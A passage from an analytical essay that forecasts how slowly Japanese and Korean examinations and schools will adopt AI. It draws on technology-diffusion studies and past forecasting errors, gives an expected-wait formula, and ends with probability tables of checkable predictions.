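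Universities seem to be among the slower organisations to adopt AI. *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026) found that the obstacles include assessment rules and governance as well as people's skills, so training alone would not remove them.

### What forecasters got wrong

Anyone who predicts a slow response to AI should consider how badly cautious forecasts of AI progress have done. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

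| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
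| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

The errors get smaller towards the bottom of the table. Forecasters were wrong by decades about mathematics, by months about revenue and by less than two percentage points about work tasks. They were right that the wider economy would not have changed much yet. Forecasts about how people and companies use AI were much more accurate than those about what it can do, though none concerned an institution like an examination board.

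People may still be poor at forecasting institutions. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write AI 2027, published predictions for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor describe his technical predictions as eerily accurate and his social ones as mostly wrong even in direction, which he has conceded. Forecasts of examination reform could easily be wrong in either direction.

Todd's results suggest that the remaining capability dates, such as the one for long history essays, will come sooner than most people expect. If the examination still changes in 2035, an earlier capability date lengthens the adoption lag.

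### How long countries took to adopt older technologies

Economists have measured adoption lags for many technologies besides the few that schools have dealt with. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They rarely had a record of when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew later. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, following the logarithm of the number of years since adoption. That logarithm rises by 0.69 between the fifth year and the tenth, but by only 0.10 between the fiftieth and the fifty-fifth. If growth is slowing sharply, after allowing for changes in income, the country must have adopted the technology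 recently.

In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimate from the growth of merchant steam and motor fleets that the United States adopted these ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and that Japan did so in 1901. For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn left those out.

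Lags have become much shorter. In the 2008 version, the lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies. It estimates an average lag of 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Exceptions to the trend include solar power, with a lag of 56 years.

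These lags end when a country starts to use a technology, and AI has already passed that point in every examination-bound system. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites research by Phillips which found that AI spread 2.34 times as fast at one American university or college as standard diffusion models would predict. But Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, and that for inventions before 1990 this gap widened even as the lags shortened. Fast arrival is therefore weak evidence that schools will integrate AI quickly. None of these data cover a change in examination rules.

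The country results are more useful. Japan adopted twentieth-century technologies faster than the average rich country. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong adopted technologies invented since 1950 about as fast as rich countries did. Yet Japan and South Korea apparently still keep calculators out of their national examinations. That delay is therefore more likely due to something about their examinations and schools than to a general reluctance to adopt new technology.

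### The arithmetic of waiting for reform

A simple formula can be used to estimate the expected delay from an institution's timetable. Suppose an authority seriously reconsiders its examination every C years, each review produces the change with probability p, and the first new examination takes place N years after the decision.

Someone who starts waiting at a random moment is, on average, C/2 years from the next window. If a window fails, the next one comes C years later. The average number of failures before the first success is 1/p − 1, so the expected wait is:

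C/2 + C(1/p − 1) + N = C(1/p − 1/2) + N

Japan revises its curriculum about every ten years, so C is 10. Of the four changes to its national examination covered here, the ministry introduced two and withdrew two, which suggests a p of 0.5. N was about three and a half years for Informatics and will be about eight for the new curriculum, so 5 is a reasonable compromise. The expected wait is then 10 × (2 − 0.5) + 5, or 20 years, compared with 10 years if every window succeeded.

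| Years between windows (C) | Chance of success (p) | Notice in years (N) | Expected wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 5 | 40 |

When windows are ten years apart, halving the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25 adds twenty years, while shortening the notice period from five years to three saves only two. Failed attempts therefore matter much more than notice, although complaints about slow bureaucracy tend to focus on notice.

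The first row of the table resembles the English examination boards, most of which allowed calculators within two years, whereas the SAT took eighteen years. With the three and a half years of notice that the College Board gave, the formula predicts 18.5 years if windows come every ten years (C = 10) and each has a 50% chance of success (p = 0.5). It predicts 17.7 years if they come every five years with a 30% chance of success, so we cannot tell from this one case which combination is right.

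Calculators in Japan's national examination are a harder case. They have been cheap for fifty years, or about five curriculum cycles. If p were 0.5, the probability of five failures in a row would be only 3%. For five failures to be as likely as not, p would have to be about 0.13, which would make the expected wait 77 years. There may have been no windows at all, because hardly anyone with influence wanted the change.

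Four examples are also far too few to establish that p is 0.5. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, two successes and two failures would leave a 90% range from 0.19 to 0.81. The expected wait would then be between 12 and 53 years. Averaged over all possible values of p, the expected wait is 25 years, more than the original 20, because low values lengthen the wait more than high values shorten it.

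Japan's current curriculum revision is also an opportunity for change, so the wait should not be estimated as if it began at a random point in the cycle. If p is 0.5, the chance of first succeeding is 50% in 2035, 25% in 2045 and 12.5% in 2055. The average is 2045, so a forecast that gives only the average would leave out the even chance of success ten years earlier.

### Separate forecasts for use, integration and examinations

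The following estimates are for Japan, which has the clearest timetable. They combine the formula, the case histories, the surveys and a good deal of judgement. Each change should have about an 80% chance of happening within its range.

| Form of adoption in Japan | Capability date | Most likely year | 80% range | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of high school pupils use AI to study every week | 2023 | 2027 | 2026–2030 | 3–7 |
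| Most high schools have trained staff, written rules and regular lessons planned around AI | 2023 | 2035 | 2030–2045 | 7–22 |
| The Common Test asks candidates to judge an AI system's answer | 2025 | 2031 | 2028–2040 | 3–15 |
| At least a tenth of the marks in a major Common Test subject go to skills added because of AI | 2025 | 2035 | 2032–2055 | 7–30 |
| The Common Test lets candidates use a general chatbot | 2025 | After 2060 | 2040–never | 15 or more |

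Pupils' adoption of AI is the easiest to forecast because most of it has already happened. About 60% of Japanese 15-year-olds used chatbots at least occasionally in 2025, and the remaining question is how soon occasional users will start using them weekly.

The range for integration is wider. Even American schools have been slow to write AI policies, and Japanese teachers have less time to spare. But the new high school curriculum will give schools a reason to train staff from about 2032. English secondary schools had still not carefully integrated calculators after twenty years, so integration in the 2040s is quite possible.

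The three examination forecasts differ because some changes are more likely to succeed than others. Examiners could set a machine-marked question about an AI system's answer before the next curriculum, but giving such questions a tenth of the marks in a major subject probably has to wait for that curriculum. Calculators have a poor record of being allowed in examinations, which makes general chatbots less likely to be allowed. A computer-based examination with a limited AI tool could still come well before 2060.

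South Korea may change its examination sooner than Japan, since its president wants a swift overhaul and does not have to wait for a ten-year cycle. The better comparison for South Korea is perhaps the second row of the previous table, where a government could act in any year but has only a 10% chance of doing so each year, and the expected wait is 12.5 years. China is harder to judge because its central government can order a change quickly, but a mistake in the gaokao would affect more than ten million candidates.

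### Why these estimates could be wrong

The estimates rest on few cases, and people remember some of them because they went badly. Journalists and academics wrote a great deal about the SAT's calculator policy and the English-testing reform, but far fewer people write about an examination board that quietly changes a rule. There are probably many quick changes that nobody has studied, in which case the estimates are too long.

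Unfinished cases bias the estimates in the opposite direction, making them too short. The delay for calculators in Japan, for example, is counted as fifty years so far, but the full delay will be longer.

The cases are also not independent. California State University allowed calculators partly because the SAT did, so the two decisions provide less evidence than two separate ones would. Japan's two withdrawn changes were part of one reform and failed within two months of each other. Counting them as one case gives two successes and one failure, which raises p to 0.67 and lowers the basic estimate from 20 years to 15.

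People can also disagree about capability dates. Someone who requires a free tool that can answer every question on the Common Test might choose 2027 instead of 2025. That would shorten the lag by two years without changing the calendar years in the forecast. The difference matters much more for a lag of three years than for one of thirty.

The most serious problem is that AI keeps improving, unlike the scientific calculators that the College Board took so long to allow. Further progress could raise p, for instance if AI marking becomes good enough to remove the main obstacle to essays. It could also lower p, since officials may prefer to wait until the technology stabilises.

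Some people expect a much sharper break. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would begin to improve itself rapidly within two to ten years. Even Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the normal-technology view only "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. If AI soon did most of the work that graduates now do, the length of Japan's curriculum cycle would be a poor guide to how fast education would change. Examinations might lose their purpose, or families might compete even harder for the few remaining careers.

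The lag for AI could also be longer than past lags. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, argues that society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions, and that this one could take a century. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they treat this as a reason to reform institutions. In drug testing, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster instead of accepting that trials take years. An education ministry could likewise ask how to shorten its ten-year cycle.

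### What could shorten the delay

A crisis could speed up changes to what the examination tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a cheating scandal or technical failure large enough to force a review, and that half of such reviews lead to the change. The chance of the change happening this way within ten years would then be about 22%. But a crisis has this effect only if the public blames the questions as well as the cheats. A scandal over smart glasses might lead only to stricter searches, as one did at South Korean universities in 2026.

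Falling numbers of applicants would reduce the examination's influence on teaching more gradually. A university that struggles to fill its places has little reason to rank applicants precisely, and it can admit more of them through interviews or recommendations. Fewer pupils might then organise their school years around the Common Test, even if the test itself stayed the same. The influence would probably not weaken at the high schools that prepare pupils for the most selective universities.

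Employers could have the largest effect if they started hiring based on their own supervised tests instead of which university applicants attended. This would raise p in the formula, because a ministry would face less resistance from parents. But families would be slow to notice, so a change in hiring in 2028 might not affect many of them until the early 2030s.

### Four forecasts that can be checked

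| Forecast | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Common Test does not allow any candidate to use a general chatbot, except perhaps as a disability accommodation | January 2030 | 98% |
| At least one Common Test question has asked candidates to judge or correct text presented as an AI system's answer | January 2030 | 35% |
| The Suneung has included at least one essay question that counts towards the score | November 2032 | 25% |
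| Fewer than 15% of Japanese 15-year-olds never or almost never use chatbots for the study tasks in the OECD's survey, down from almost 40% in 2025 | Next PISA results with a comparable question | 80% |

The second and third forecasts are the most informative because either outcome is plausible. If the Common Test included such a question by 2028, that would suggest examiners can respond to AI without waiting for a new curriculum, and the later dates for Japan should be earlier. If South Korea abandoned its essay plan because of concerns about marking, as Japan did in 2019, p should be lower for any reform that depends on judging long answers. We would learn little if the first forecast came true, but if it failed, most of the reasoning behind these estimates would be wrong.
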